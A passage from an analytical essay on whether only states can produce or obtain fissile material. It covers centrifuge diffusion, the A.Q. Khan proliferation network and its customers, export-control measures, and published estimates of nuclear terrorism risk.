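A declassified study by the industrial firm Union Carbide, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that a highly industrial country such as Germany or Sweden would need about five years to produce HEU with centrifuges. It estimated that a country with limited industry, such as Israel or Brazil, would need about six and a half years to get nuclear weapons. Large differences in industrial strength therefore made only a small difference in time. But even the best-equipped countries would need years, which is a long time for a group that has to hide from the police.

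If so many countries could make fissile material, something else must explain why only nine have nuclear weapons. In *3 Questions*, Kemp told MIT News that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. He thinks most states are satisfied with being able to build one if they need it. They value their economic and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and many see renouncing the bomb as part of being a responsible country. He therefore wants governments to rely less on export controls and do more to reduce the threats and the desire for status that make states want the weapon.

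The $20 million is the bottom of a range, and it covers building a plant but not learning how to build one. A team that has to work out why its machines keep breaking must also pay for the broken machines and years of salaries. Iraq spent fifty times as much on a programme that included centrifuges, and did not finish. Kemp accepts that running a research programme is still hard, but he claims that nobody can reliably stop a competent country from succeeding by refusing to sell it things.

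Kemp also holds that centrifuges make a secret programme enormously difficult to detect. Iran is a current test of this claim. On 12 June 2025 it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel and the United States began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear facilities, and the visit never took place. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its member states in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the campaign's targets.

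This gives Kemp considerable support. Inspectors and intelligence services have watched few countries as closely as Iran, yet inspectors still cannot locate a plant whose existence Iran itself declared. Similarly, outsiders identified North Korea's centrifuge plant at Yongbyon only when the North Koreans showed it to a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker.

However, the Isfahan case is a limited test. Iran is refusing access, so the agency's ignorance reflects a political decision as well as the small size of centrifuges. American or Israeli intelligence may know more than the inspectors do. Nobody outside Iran has shown that the plant ever enriched anything, and the bombers found Iran's other enrichment plants and destroyed or badly damaged them. Hymans had warned in 2012 against assuming that Iran was hiding better centrifuges elsewhere, because the activities it had tried to hide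 in the past were often at an early stage or going badly. A state can also admit that it has a plant and forbid inspectors to enter, which a private group cannot do.

### Organization and know-how

Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, found that nuclear weapons projects became slower and failed more often as the technology spread, which suggests that technology was not the main limit. All seven states that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that had begun since then, three had a bomb by 2012, after about 17 years on average. Six had failed, and Iran's outcome was undecided.

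Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, even with only sixteen decided cases. If the starting date had no effect, the probability that all six failures would fall among the nine later projects would be 84 in 8,008, or about 1 in 95.

Hymans blames management. A weapons project needs large numbers of scientists and technicians to cooperate, admit mistakes and think for themselves. The early projects mostly allowed this, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later projects were in countries with weak civil services, where rulers tried to motivate scientists through greed and fear, and the scientists responded by avoiding attention and blaming one another.

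Hymans's main example is Iraq. In the mid-1980s Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear programme. He made scientists compete, which led them to repeat work others had finished, and he ordered abrupt changes of technical direction. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to get the first machine running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and told him one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive rotor cracked in its first test. After the Gulf War, inspectors found large, well-equipped secret facilities, and Hymans believes a motivated team could have used them to build a bomb within a couple of years.

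Hymans also considers other explanations for the slowdown. He agrees that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced the bomb, helped, but its export controls and inspections became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after projects began to slow. Military strikes have a mixed record, since Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to a weapons project. National wealth does not explain which projects succeeded. China succeeded despite a famine, while Iraq and Libya failed despite their oil. Libya never unpacked much of the equipment it had bought.

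Hibbs (2013), reviewing Hymans's book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, agrees that how leaders organize their nuclear assets probably determines whether they get the bomb. But it is easy to call a programme badly managed once it has failed, and Hymans admits that the quality of state institutions is hard to measure. The later projects also began in countries with less industry and faced more outside opposition, so his evidence cannot fully separate the effects of bad management from those of these disadvantages. This is less of a problem in the Iraqi case, where the steps between bad management and failure are known: the false estimate, the impossible deadline and the broken rotor.

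Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, emphasizes the skills of the people doing the work. In *Nuclear terrorism's fatal assumptions* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2007), she objects to the view that a state or group with the right material and equipment is only a few steps from a weapon. Written designs and instructions are of little use without the tacit knowledge of experienced people. The Soviet Union had serious trouble reproducing the American bomb even with information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain had trouble too, although its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project.

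Her most detailed example comes from biological weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union wanted its plant at Stepnogorsk to produce an anthrax weapon that other Soviet plants had already made. The plant received samples, some 400 pages of instructions and 65 experienced specialists, and still took about five years. A group working from documents alone would presumably do much worse.

All three projects eventually succeeded, however. The need for tacit knowledge delayed the Soviet and British governments, but they could pay their specialists until the problems were solved. Kemp's history also counts against the strongest version of Ouagrham-Gormley's view. If 14 countries acquired centrifuges with small teams and few resources, people can develop much of the necessary skill on their own. Her argument is therefore most convincing for organizations that cannot keep a project going through a long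 delay.

### Why states failed and groups never succeeded

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their titles suggest. Kemp asks which countries could develop a centrifuge, including those that did not want a bomb, while Hymans asks what happened to countries that did want one. A country that can build working centrifuges may never try to make a weapon, or may try and mismanage the project. In his MIT News interview, Kemp conceded that internal politics, bureaucracy and culture seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq, and would remain important barriers for a small subset of future proliferators.

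Hymans better explains why some states tried and failed. Iraq had money, equipment, ten years and enough secrecy to hide most of its work, but it lacked an organization in which an engineer could safely tell his superior that a machine would take two years. Kemp better explains why far more states never tried, since a lack of technical ability can hardly be the reason Sweden or Italy has no nuclear weapons.

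Kemp claims that centrifuges are within reach of nearly all states. In a comment under his blog post, Milan goes further, suggesting that moderately well-resourced organizations could plausibly enrich uranium in secret. The low price supports his view, but what is cheap for a country may not be cheap for a group. A country's engineers have usually trained at its universities and worked in its industries, and they can order parts and run tests without fear of arrest. A secret group has to find such people, trust them and keep them together, and any of them might go to the police.

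A group may lack time more than anything else. Successful projects since 1970 took 17 years on average. Aum had about three years between Asahara's visit to Russia and the police raids that followed the subway attack. Al-Qaeda had about five years in Afghanistan under Taliban protection, and mostly looked for material or weapons that others had made. RAND found that the group had made little progress in designing or building a weapon, and concluded that neither ample resources nor a state's protection guarantees success.

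The need for practice makes the shortage of time worse. People acquire tacit knowledge by failing repeatedly and finding out why, and a hunted organization cannot keep funding failures as a government can. Bad management probably also hurts a group more than a state. Asahara's whims resemble Kamel's, but Kamel ran a state programme that could survive a cracked rotor, whereas Aum's leaders were working towards a date set by their own prophecy.

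The claim that only states can produce fissile material still fits everything that has happened, but the reasons for it have changed. In 1945 the size and cost of the plants would have been enough to keep everyone else out. If Kemp is right, the barrier is now mainly skill, organization and years of protection from arrest. That barrier is less certain because it depends on people rather than the physics of uranium, and anything that supplied the missing skill would weaken it. Its strength is also partly a guess, because no rich, patient group with secure territory is known to have made a sustained attempt at enrichment or reprocessing, and the record therefore can't tell us how close a determined one could come.

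## The A.Q. Khan network and how far it lowered the barrier

A government or group that lacks the skill to make fissile material can try to buy that skill. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who built Pakistan's centrifuge programme, was offering enrichment technology to other governments by 1984, and kept selling it until American and British intelligence exposed him in 2003. If buying the technology can replace years of practice, his customers should have been making fissile material soon after they paid him.

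### From buying to selling

Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium for power reactors. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered to help Pakistan's government. He went home at the end of 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs and soon took charge of an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

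Pakistan's industry was too weak to make centrifuges without foreign help, so Khan bought parts, materials and advice abroad, mostly from European companies. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) traces his later export business to this purchasing operation. By 1978 other governments were alarmed, and in April 1979 the United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan. According to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khan later said that the enrichment plant at Kahuta was producing weapons-grade uranium by 1982. If that is true, the aid cutoff made little difference to the plant.

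In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell him centrifuge technology. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) records that Libya turned the offer down. The meeting came to light only two decades later. Iran became his first major customer in 1987. Around that time, Khan and his colleagues were publishing technical journal articles with information that Western governments treated as secret. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that the articles also served as advertisements.

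In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man claiming to represent Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraq's nuclear officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample. The Gulf War began three months later, and the officials told inspectors afterwards that they had never received a sample. UN inspectors found the correspondence in 1995 on a farm belonging to Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's nuclear programme.

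Albright and Hinderstein think Khan wanted money but also acted out of pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western controls. Some of his suppliers had their own justifications. When customs investigators asked Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had long supplied Pakistan's programme, how he could help the country get the bomb, he replied that "if everybody's got a big stick that's more security for the world", according to an interview relayed by the Carnegie Endowment (2006). Gallois had made a similar argument for a Danish submarine.

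American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. On 4 October 2003 a German-owned ship, the BBC China, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on its way from Dubai to Tripoli, and officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts. According to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the seizure let the American and British governments show how much they knew without exposing their informants. It also strengthened their position in talks already under way with the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme on 19 December.

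Pakistan's government hesitated to arrest Khan, whom most Pakistanis considered a national hero. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, recalled warning President Pervez Musharraf in early 2004 that the United States would publish what it knew within a few weeks. Pakistan then detained Khan. In February he confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he took full responsibility in a televised apology quoted in The Dispatch (2021). The government gave him a conditional pardon and put him under house arrest. It prosecuted none of his colleagues and refused to let foreign investigators question him. He died in 2021.

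### How the business worked

Khan's network could supply almost everything a government needed to enrich uranium, which no other illegal supplier has been able to do. His laboratory had the drawings and manufacturing manuals. It also had a stock of used centrifuges, because Pakistan was replacing its first model, the P1, with the more productive P2. The network could fill small orders from this surplus, but large ones required new production.

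Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe how the network handled its largest order, 10,000 P2 centrifuges for Libya. Each machine had roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The network divided the work among about half a dozen workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, choosing each for what it could make. Scomi Precision Engineering, a factory in Malaysia, was responsible for 15 percent of the parts, including those on the BBC China. Workshops in Turkey assembled electrical equipment. A South African company, Tradefin, built the system for feeding uranium gas through the plant. It also tried and failed to make the rotors, the parts that spin.

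B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman living in Dubai, organized sales and handled the money. Malaysian police named Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer, as the man who allegedly supervised production at Scomi. His father, Friedrich, had earlier been suspected of supplying Pakistan and Iraq. The CIA also recruited three of the Tinners, according to a 2010 assessment listed on the Institute for Science and International Security's page for Albright's book *Peddling Peril*. The page also lists an account of the end of their Swiss criminal case in 2012.

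Many of the people who made the parts did not know what they were for. Scomi's owners seem not to have known, but the head of Tradefin told prosecutors that he had known he was working on an enrichment plant. Estimates of the network's size depend on who is counted. At the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), Representative Gary Ackerman spoke of at least 30 companies and middlemen in ten countries. The IAEA traced Libya's order for P2 centrifuges alone to companies in 13 countries.

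### Iran and North Korea

Iran bought drawings and sample centrifuges in 1987. In the mid-1990s it received about 500 P1 machines, some of them retired from Pakistan's plant, and the drawings for the P2. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that 500 P1s could produce only about a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb each year, so Iran still had to learn to make centrifuges itself. In April 2006, 19 years after its first purchase, Iran announced that it had enriched uranium for the first time. RUSI reports that it has since developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium to various levels.

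Iran has always denied receiving a weapon design. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that the network offered designs to all its customers, because it had offered one to Iraq and delivered one to Libya.

North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment in about 2000. Ackerman said that Pakistan got missiles in return, and if so, this was at least partly a deal between governments. North Korea chose the better P2 design and quickly learned to make the parts at home. The plant that Siegfried Hecker saw in 2010 appeared to have about 2,000 working centrifuges.

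North Korea had already tested a bomb in 2006, but it used plutonium from its own reactor. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, therefore concludes that Khan did not materially speed up the first North Korean test. Fitzpatrick (2007), who edited a dossier on the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, gives Khan more of the blame in *Nuclear Black Markets*. North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme in 1994 under an agreement with the United States. When the United States learned about the centrifuges, the agreement collapsed, North Korea restarted its plutonium work, and the test followed. The two accounts are compatible because the centrifuges helped end the agreement that had been delaying the bomb without contributing to the bomb itself.

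### Libya

Libya is the only customer whose purchases investigators understand reasonably well, because it gave up its programme and opened its records and sites to inspectors. But many of the records were missing, and the IAEA described parts of Libya's account only as "not inconsistent" with its findings, meaning it had found nothing to contradict those parts but too little to confirm them.

Libya first tried to develop centrifuges in the early 1980s with the help of a foreign expert, who left in 1992 without having produced a working machine. Khan made his offer in 1984, but the Libyan official who heard it decided that the country lacked the people and industry to use it, even though it had oil revenue, a Soviet research reactor and more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger.

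Libya changed its mind in 1989 and made a deal with Khan. It received some drawings and components in January 1991, and its officials felt they had overpaid. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya returned to the network in 1995, and the first complete centrifuges arrived in 1997. They came assembled, yet the Libyans did not successfully test a single one until October 2000. They then began to install three small cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment to another site for security reasons.

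The far larger P2 order dates from this period. The IAEA's report makes it possible to compare what Libya wanted with what it had when it renounced the programme:

| Item | Ordered or discussed | Received by December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 centrifuges | 220 | 20 assembled, parts for 200 more |
| P2 centrifuges | 10,000 | 2 samples and many parts, but no rotating parts |
| Uranium gas | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes |
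| Enriched uranium | To be made in Libya | None |

Libya had also bought a workshop for making centrifuge parts, and most of the machine tools for it had arrived. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network sent documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon, based on an old Chinese warhead. Libya later handed them to inspectors. According to Albright and Hinderstein, the set was detailed but incomplete. Libya said it had done nothing with the documents and had not even checked whether they were any good. The IAEA found no sign of weapons work and concluded that the country could not design or make the components of a weapon.

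Nobody has published a firm figure for what Libya paid. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that the agency believed Khan had charged $100 million. When American officials mentioned this to the Libyans, the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million. RUSI takes the story as evidence that illegal suppliers can charge what they like. But a plant with 10,000 P2 centrifuges could have made enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year. If the price covered the whole plant, Libya was paying $10 million to $20 million for each bomb's worth of annual capacity, close to the $20 million that Kemp suggested a plant making enough for one bomb a year might cost. That was a reasonable price for a working plant, but a terrible one for the crates of parts Libya received, which could not be assembled into a single complete P2.

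Libya had no bomb in 2003 partly because Gaddafi stopped. Parts for the P2 centrifuges had been arriving in quantity for only a year. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that if nobody had exposed the network, Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years and then produced significant amounts of HEU. Fitzpatrick thought Libya could have had a bomb by 2007. Because the network's main sale was cut short, nobody can know whether it would have given Libya a bomb.

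The P1 purchases are better evidence, because nobody interrupted them. Libya took more than three years to successfully test a ready-made machine, and after nearly five years it had no complete cascade. An optimistic forecast has to assume that the same organization would have done much better with a hundred times as many centrifuges of a more demanding kind, and that someone would have supplied the rotors, which Tradefin could not make. For these reasons, Fitzpatrick's date seems too early. Albright and Hinderstein's is more plausible, because the network was offering training and continuing technical help, but even theirs would have put Libya's first significant amount of weapon material at least a dozen years after its return to Khan in 1995.

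### How far the barrier fell

Khan's contemporaries were alarmed that he seemed to have taken the bomb out of the hands of governments. RUSI's earlier article *The Khan network* calls the network the first private enterprise to control all the necessary elements of a nuclear weapons programme. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, published an analysis arguing that Pakistan's leaders were irresponsible guardians of their weapons if they had known about the sales. If they had not, the technology, the designs and the supply network had all escaped state control, which might be worse.

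Private businessmen in the Khan network found the factories, placed the orders, and shipped centrifuge parts around the world. Fitzpatrick judged that Khan had significantly lowered the technical barriers to nuclear weapons by selling equipment freely and putting the designs on computer disks. The IAEA was disturbed that so much of the information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form. Inspectors found that network members had substantial information on making a weapon, some of it more up to date than a related document found in Iran. *Network used net to diffuse knowhow* (2008), a report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, pointed out that electronic files could reach an unlimited number of clients, whether governments or individuals. Albright and Hinderstein feared that surviving copies of the files could become the core of another network.

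But Khan's business depended on a state programme, so "private enterprise" is a misleading description. Pakistan's government had paid for the years of trial and error in which his staff learned to make centrifuges work, and the first machines he sold were ones it had discarded. IAEA inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on Libya's equipment, compared them with components from Pakistan, and accepted that the traces had come in with the imports. Pakistan's leaders may also have known more than they admitted. Many experts doubt Khan's statement that he acted alone, and Albright and Hinderstein think official knowledge or approval was most likely in the case of North Korea.

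So far as anyone knows, the network never sold fissile material. It sold the means to produce it, and the buyer still needed a site, a large staff and time. At the hearing, Ackerman suggested that Home Depot, which sells tools and materials to people who do their own building, was a better comparison for Khan's business than Wal-Mart, the one critics of the time liked to make. He meant this as a warning, but having to do their own building also explains why the customers took so long.

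Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, argued that the danger had been exaggerated. He found that none of Iran, Libya and North Korea had been able to cut its development time significantly, and he attributed this to their lack of tacit knowledge. A customer whose centrifuges keep breaking needs advice from people who have run such machines, and these people were in Pakistan or close to Khan. Customers therefore depended on one hub and had little to offer each other, so a government that wanted to break up the network could concentrate on the hub. Montgomery preferred to do this with both threats and rewards, and he argued against trying to overthrow the regimes that were buying.

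Montgomery goes further in a later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, and argues that Khan's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall. The design Khan stole was complicated, and Urenco had already abandoned it. Pakistan dropped its plans for a simpler centrifuge to build it, and by Kemp's estimate took six years to finish, whereas countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two on average. Iran and Libya then got the same troublesome machine, with worn-out parts and no quality control. Because all the customers used similar components, Western agencies also learned what to look for, tightened export controls, and found it easier to sabotage Iran's plant.

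Montgomery is persuasive about the delays but less so about the overall effect. He has to show that the customers would have done better without Khan, and the evidence differs between countries. Libya had already worked on centrifuges with a foreign expert for about a decade without results, so it is hard to believe that Khan held it back. Iran had more engineers and might well have developed a simple centrifuge by itself, as Kemp's history of other countries suggests. Albright and Hinderstein think instead that Khan's drawings let Iran skip many difficult research steps, and that it would probably not have learned to enrich uranium without him. The disagreement can't be settled, but Iran's large enrichment industry did grow out of the machines Khan sold it.

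His argument about traceability also depends on governments tracing the conspicuous parts and acting in time. Western intelligence services had watched Khan since the late 1970s, and in the early 1990s they suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran, but they did not stop him until 2003.

Montgomery's 2005 claim about the hub has held up better. Members of Congress worried in 2007 that the network was still operating under new management, since some of Khan's partners had worked fairly independently of him and few were in prison. RUSI found in 2023 that no network quite like it had appeared in the two decades since the seizure. By 2007, Fitzpatrick had already noticed that most illegal suppliers had become individuals selling particular items that also had civilian uses. The files have presumably survived somewhere, but without the people around Khan, nobody is known to have used them to build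 another full-service business.

All of the network's known customers were governments, and price does not explain this. Libya's order cost $100 million to $200 million, which Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded. Al-Qaeda would have needed three to seven years of its income. A buyer also needed somewhere to install thousands of machines and people who could run them, and Libya struggled with this even though it had a whole country to work in. A private group would have had the same technical problems without a state's protection. Khan may also have preferred to deal with governments, and there is no record of him refusing a non-state group that asked for centrifuges. Investigators have never been certain that they identified every customer.

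The network therefore lowered the barrier for governments that had or could build a competent organization, and North Korea gained the most from this. The network made equipment easier for Libya to find but did not solve the problem of using it. There is no evidence that it brought fissile material within reach of anyone smaller than a state, but Libya's failure is weaker evidence about what a technically gifted group could do than about what another badly run government could do.

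### The Pakistani scientists who met al-Qaeda

Khan travelled to 18 countries between 1997 and 2003, including Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its bases until late 2001. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that he or his associates offered al-Qaeda help, but the only evidence they give is a visit. Ackerman told the 2007 hearing that Congress still did not know whether anyone in the network had been in contact with al-Qaeda.

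The evidence is much better for two Pakistanis outside Khan's network, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed. Both had retired from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, the rival of Khan's laboratory, and Mahmood had worked on enrichment in the 1970s until Khan displaced him. They ran a charity, Ummah Tameer-e-Nau, that worked in Afghanistan under the Taliban. In August 2001 they met Osama bin Laden and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri there and discussed nuclear weapons. Pakistan detained the two scientists that autumn, after the September 11 attacks, and later released them without trial. The American government froze the charity's assets in December 2001.

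According to Tenet's memoirs, the scientists told bin Laden at the meeting that the hardest part of making a bomb was getting the fissile material, and he asked what would happen if he already had some. Nobody has shown that he did. The scientists had worked on reactors and nuclear materials but had not designed weapons, so their advice would have been of limited use. Even so, the meeting shows that a terrorist group could meet privately with experienced members of a state nuclear programme. The scientists identified the same obstacle as Chesney had, and their advice could not remove it. Khan's associates might have been more useful to al-Qaeda because they could supply equipment, but the group would have needed years in a safe place to use it, and it lost its Afghan refuge within months.

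### Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The network exploited weak export controls. The main exporters of nuclear technology coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is voluntary. Malaysia was not a member and had weak controls. South Africa and Turkey were members but did not enforce the rules properly, and Albright and Hinderstein note that membership even made it easier for companies there to import sensitive goods without checks on where they would end up. According to Fitzpatrick, the network's activities broke no law in some countries.

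The UN Security Council tried to close these gaps in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every state to criminalize helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to control exports of the relevant goods, and to protect dangerous materials on its territory. Earlier agreements applied only to the governments that joined them and mostly covered what governments themselves could do. In theory, a manufacturer like Scomi could no longer legally take such an order in any country.

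Three years later, Fitzpatrick called the follow-through "feeble, to the point of negligence". Many countries still had no laws on trade in nuclear goods, more had laws they had not put into practice, and only a handful investigated violations thoroughly and punished them severely. The resolution sets no common standard for export controls and gives no one the job of checking whether states apply them. Fitzpatrick wanted the IAEA to do this. He also thought the light sentences for Khan's associates would deter few people. Of the roughly 40 associates whom governments or journalists had publicly identified, only a handful were in prison.

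The Proliferation Security Initiative deals with shipments that get past these controls. President George W. Bush announced it in May 2003, and more than 100 governments have since endorsed it. They agree to share intelligence and to stop ships, aircraft and vehicles carrying weapons of mass destruction or the means to make them. The initiative has no headquarters or budget. When Fitzpatrick wrote, it gave participants no general right to board foreign ships on the high seas. A 2005 amendment to a maritime treaty was meant to help with boarding, but it binds only countries that ratify it.

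Supporters cite the BBC China seizure as the initiative's great success. Albright and Hinderstein agree that it demonstrated the initiative's value, but they add that searchers missed many centrifuge parts from Turkey on the same ship, and those parts went on to Libya. Officials had tracked the Malaysian parts from the factory but did not know about the Turkish ones. An agreement to stop ships depends on knowing which containers to open, and in this case that knowledge came from years of spying on one network.

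It is hard to tell how much either measure has achieved since. No one like Khan has emerged, which is consistent with success, but his arrest and the shortage of people with his experience could explain that equally well. RUSI reports that Iran and North Korea continued to buy what they needed abroad for themselves, much as Khan had done for Pakistan in the 1970s. A determined government could therefore still find some suppliers, though tighter controls probably made them more expensive and less reliable.

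Both measures also work better against smugglers than against a government that sells deliberately. North Korea helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, which was still under construction when Israel bombed it in 2007, three years after Resolution 1540. RUSI warns that North Korea could pose a threat like Khan's. The country has mastered much of the technology, needs money, and already runs a procurement network that it could use for exports. Its leaders would almost certainly have to approve such sales, so a repeat of the Khan affair might not involve a rogue scientist.

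## Nuclear terrorism: obtaining the material without making it

A group that gets finished fissile material does not need centrifuges, experienced engineers or years of protection from the police. Bin Laden raised this possibility when he asked the two Pakistani scientists what would happen if he already had some. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody outside a government can get the material by theft, purchase or gift.

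That premise depends on how well some two dozen governments guard the material and on none of them ever choosing to give it away, so a single large failure would refute it.

### Stocks and thefts

The world's stocks of HEU and separated plutonium are far larger than any group would need, and more than 20 countries hold some of them. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts whom the National Academies cite, estimated that the world had 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium in May 2022. The HEU figure could be off by about 125 tonnes either way, which by the IAEA's estimate of how much a bomb takes is enough for about 5,000 bombs. This margin reflects what outsiders cannot find out about the stocks, and does not mean that anyone has lost 125 tonnes.

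Governments have reduced the civilian part of the uranium stock. By 2018, 32 countries and Taiwan had got rid of all their HEU, and governments had removed more than 7 tonnes of weapons-usable material from over 100 sites. That is less than one percent of the world total. But Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, argues in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) that the danger of theft depends less on tonnage than on how many sites there are, how good security is at the worst of them, and how many people have access. A site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than a site with enough for ten, since either has as much as a thief would need. Clearing the sites therefore did more good than one would expect from the weight removed.

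Progress has slowed since a series of international summits on nuclear security ended in 2016. Twenty-two countries still hold at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, and about 85 facilities still run on HEU. Civilian plutonium stocks are growing because five countries reprocess used reactor fuel and reuse the plutonium as fuel. They rose by 51 tonnes in ten years to 371 tonnes, enough for more than 46,000 bombs by the National Academies' estimate.

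Thieves have already taken some material. By 2005, governments had confirmed to the IAEA 18 seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium. Graham Allison, a political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, writes in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009) that the agency's trafficking database then listed 1,266 incidents from 99 countries over 12 years, so only about one in seventy involved material fit for a weapon. The political scientist John Mueller, a persistent critic of Allison, counted ten known thefts of HEU in a decade, totaling less than 16 pounds (about 7 kilograms), far short of what a bomb needs.

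The seizures support both men. The amounts were small, and Bunn found that none of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer or come close to a sale. But he also told the US Senate in 2008 that nearly all the seized material had gone unmissed until the police found it. If owners do not notice their losses, there may be many more thefts than the known ones. Bunn adds that competent thieves with good connections may be the ones who never get caught.

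### Al-Qaeda's attempts

Al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons is at least as well documented as any other group's. Bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Allison quotes the 9/11 Commission's finding that the group had tried to obtain or make nuclear weapons for at least ten years. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) reports that in 2003 bin Laden sought and received a ruling from a radical Saudi cleric on using nuclear weapons against American civilians. The cleric ruled that such an attack would be permissible, even if it killed ten million, if nothing else would stop American actions against Muslims. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024) adds that al-Qaeda tried to steal material and recruit scientists, and ran tests in Afghanistan that used no nuclear material. Like Aum Shinrikyo, it also tried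 to buy what it wanted.

Mueller called the evidence of al-Qaeda's nuclear intentions partly ludicrous and partly dubious. Allison replied that experts had underestimated terrorists before. In 1975 Brian Jenkins, a leading American terrorism researcher, had written that terrorists wanted a large audience more than many deaths. After the Tokyo gas attack and September 11, Jenkins concluded that many terrorists wanted both.

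Allison makes the stronger case here, but a group that wants a bomb still has to get the material for one. An American commission reported in 2005 that intelligence agencies thought al-Qaeda could build at least a crude device if it obtained fissile material, but nobody has shown that it obtained any.

The number of known attempts is also too small to show how well the barrier works. Bunn counted between three and six by all groups over the 15 years before 2006. If each attempt had a one in five chance of getting the material, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.8³, or 51 percent, for three attempts and 0.8⁶, or 26 percent, for six. The known failures are therefore about what one would expect from a strong barrier, but they would not be surprising if it were fairly weak.

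### Two calculations

Allison made the best-known forecast in a 2004 book, where he put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade at better than even unless governments did more to prevent it. Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20 percent per year. Experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years at 29 percent on average, according to the Acronym Institute's *29% probability of nuclear attack in the next ten years* (2005). Mueller, by contrast, thinks the chance that a terrorist group will get an atomic bomb is vanishingly small.

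Bunn and Mueller both worked out their estimates in public, which makes it possible to see where they part. Bunn supposes that two groups in the world want a bomb and have some chance of getting one, and that each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt. That comes to 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. Each attempt takes one of four routes:

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
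|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

One attempt in five obtains the material or a weapon. Bunn gives the group a 40 percent chance of turning this into a working bomb, and then a 70 percent chance of delivering and exploding it. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, or about one in 18. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.944^0.6 = 0.034. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.966^10 = 0.29. The arithmetic is correct, although one line of the article misprints the chance of success with a state as 0.5 instead of 0.05.

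Bunn calls his inputs one plausible set and invites readers to replace them. He also says that the match with the Lugar survey is a coincidence. Allison cites the two figures together to show that informed people take the danger seriously, but leaves out this remark. The match adds little support to either figure because neither is a measurement. Bunn chose his inputs, and the experts in the survey were guessing.

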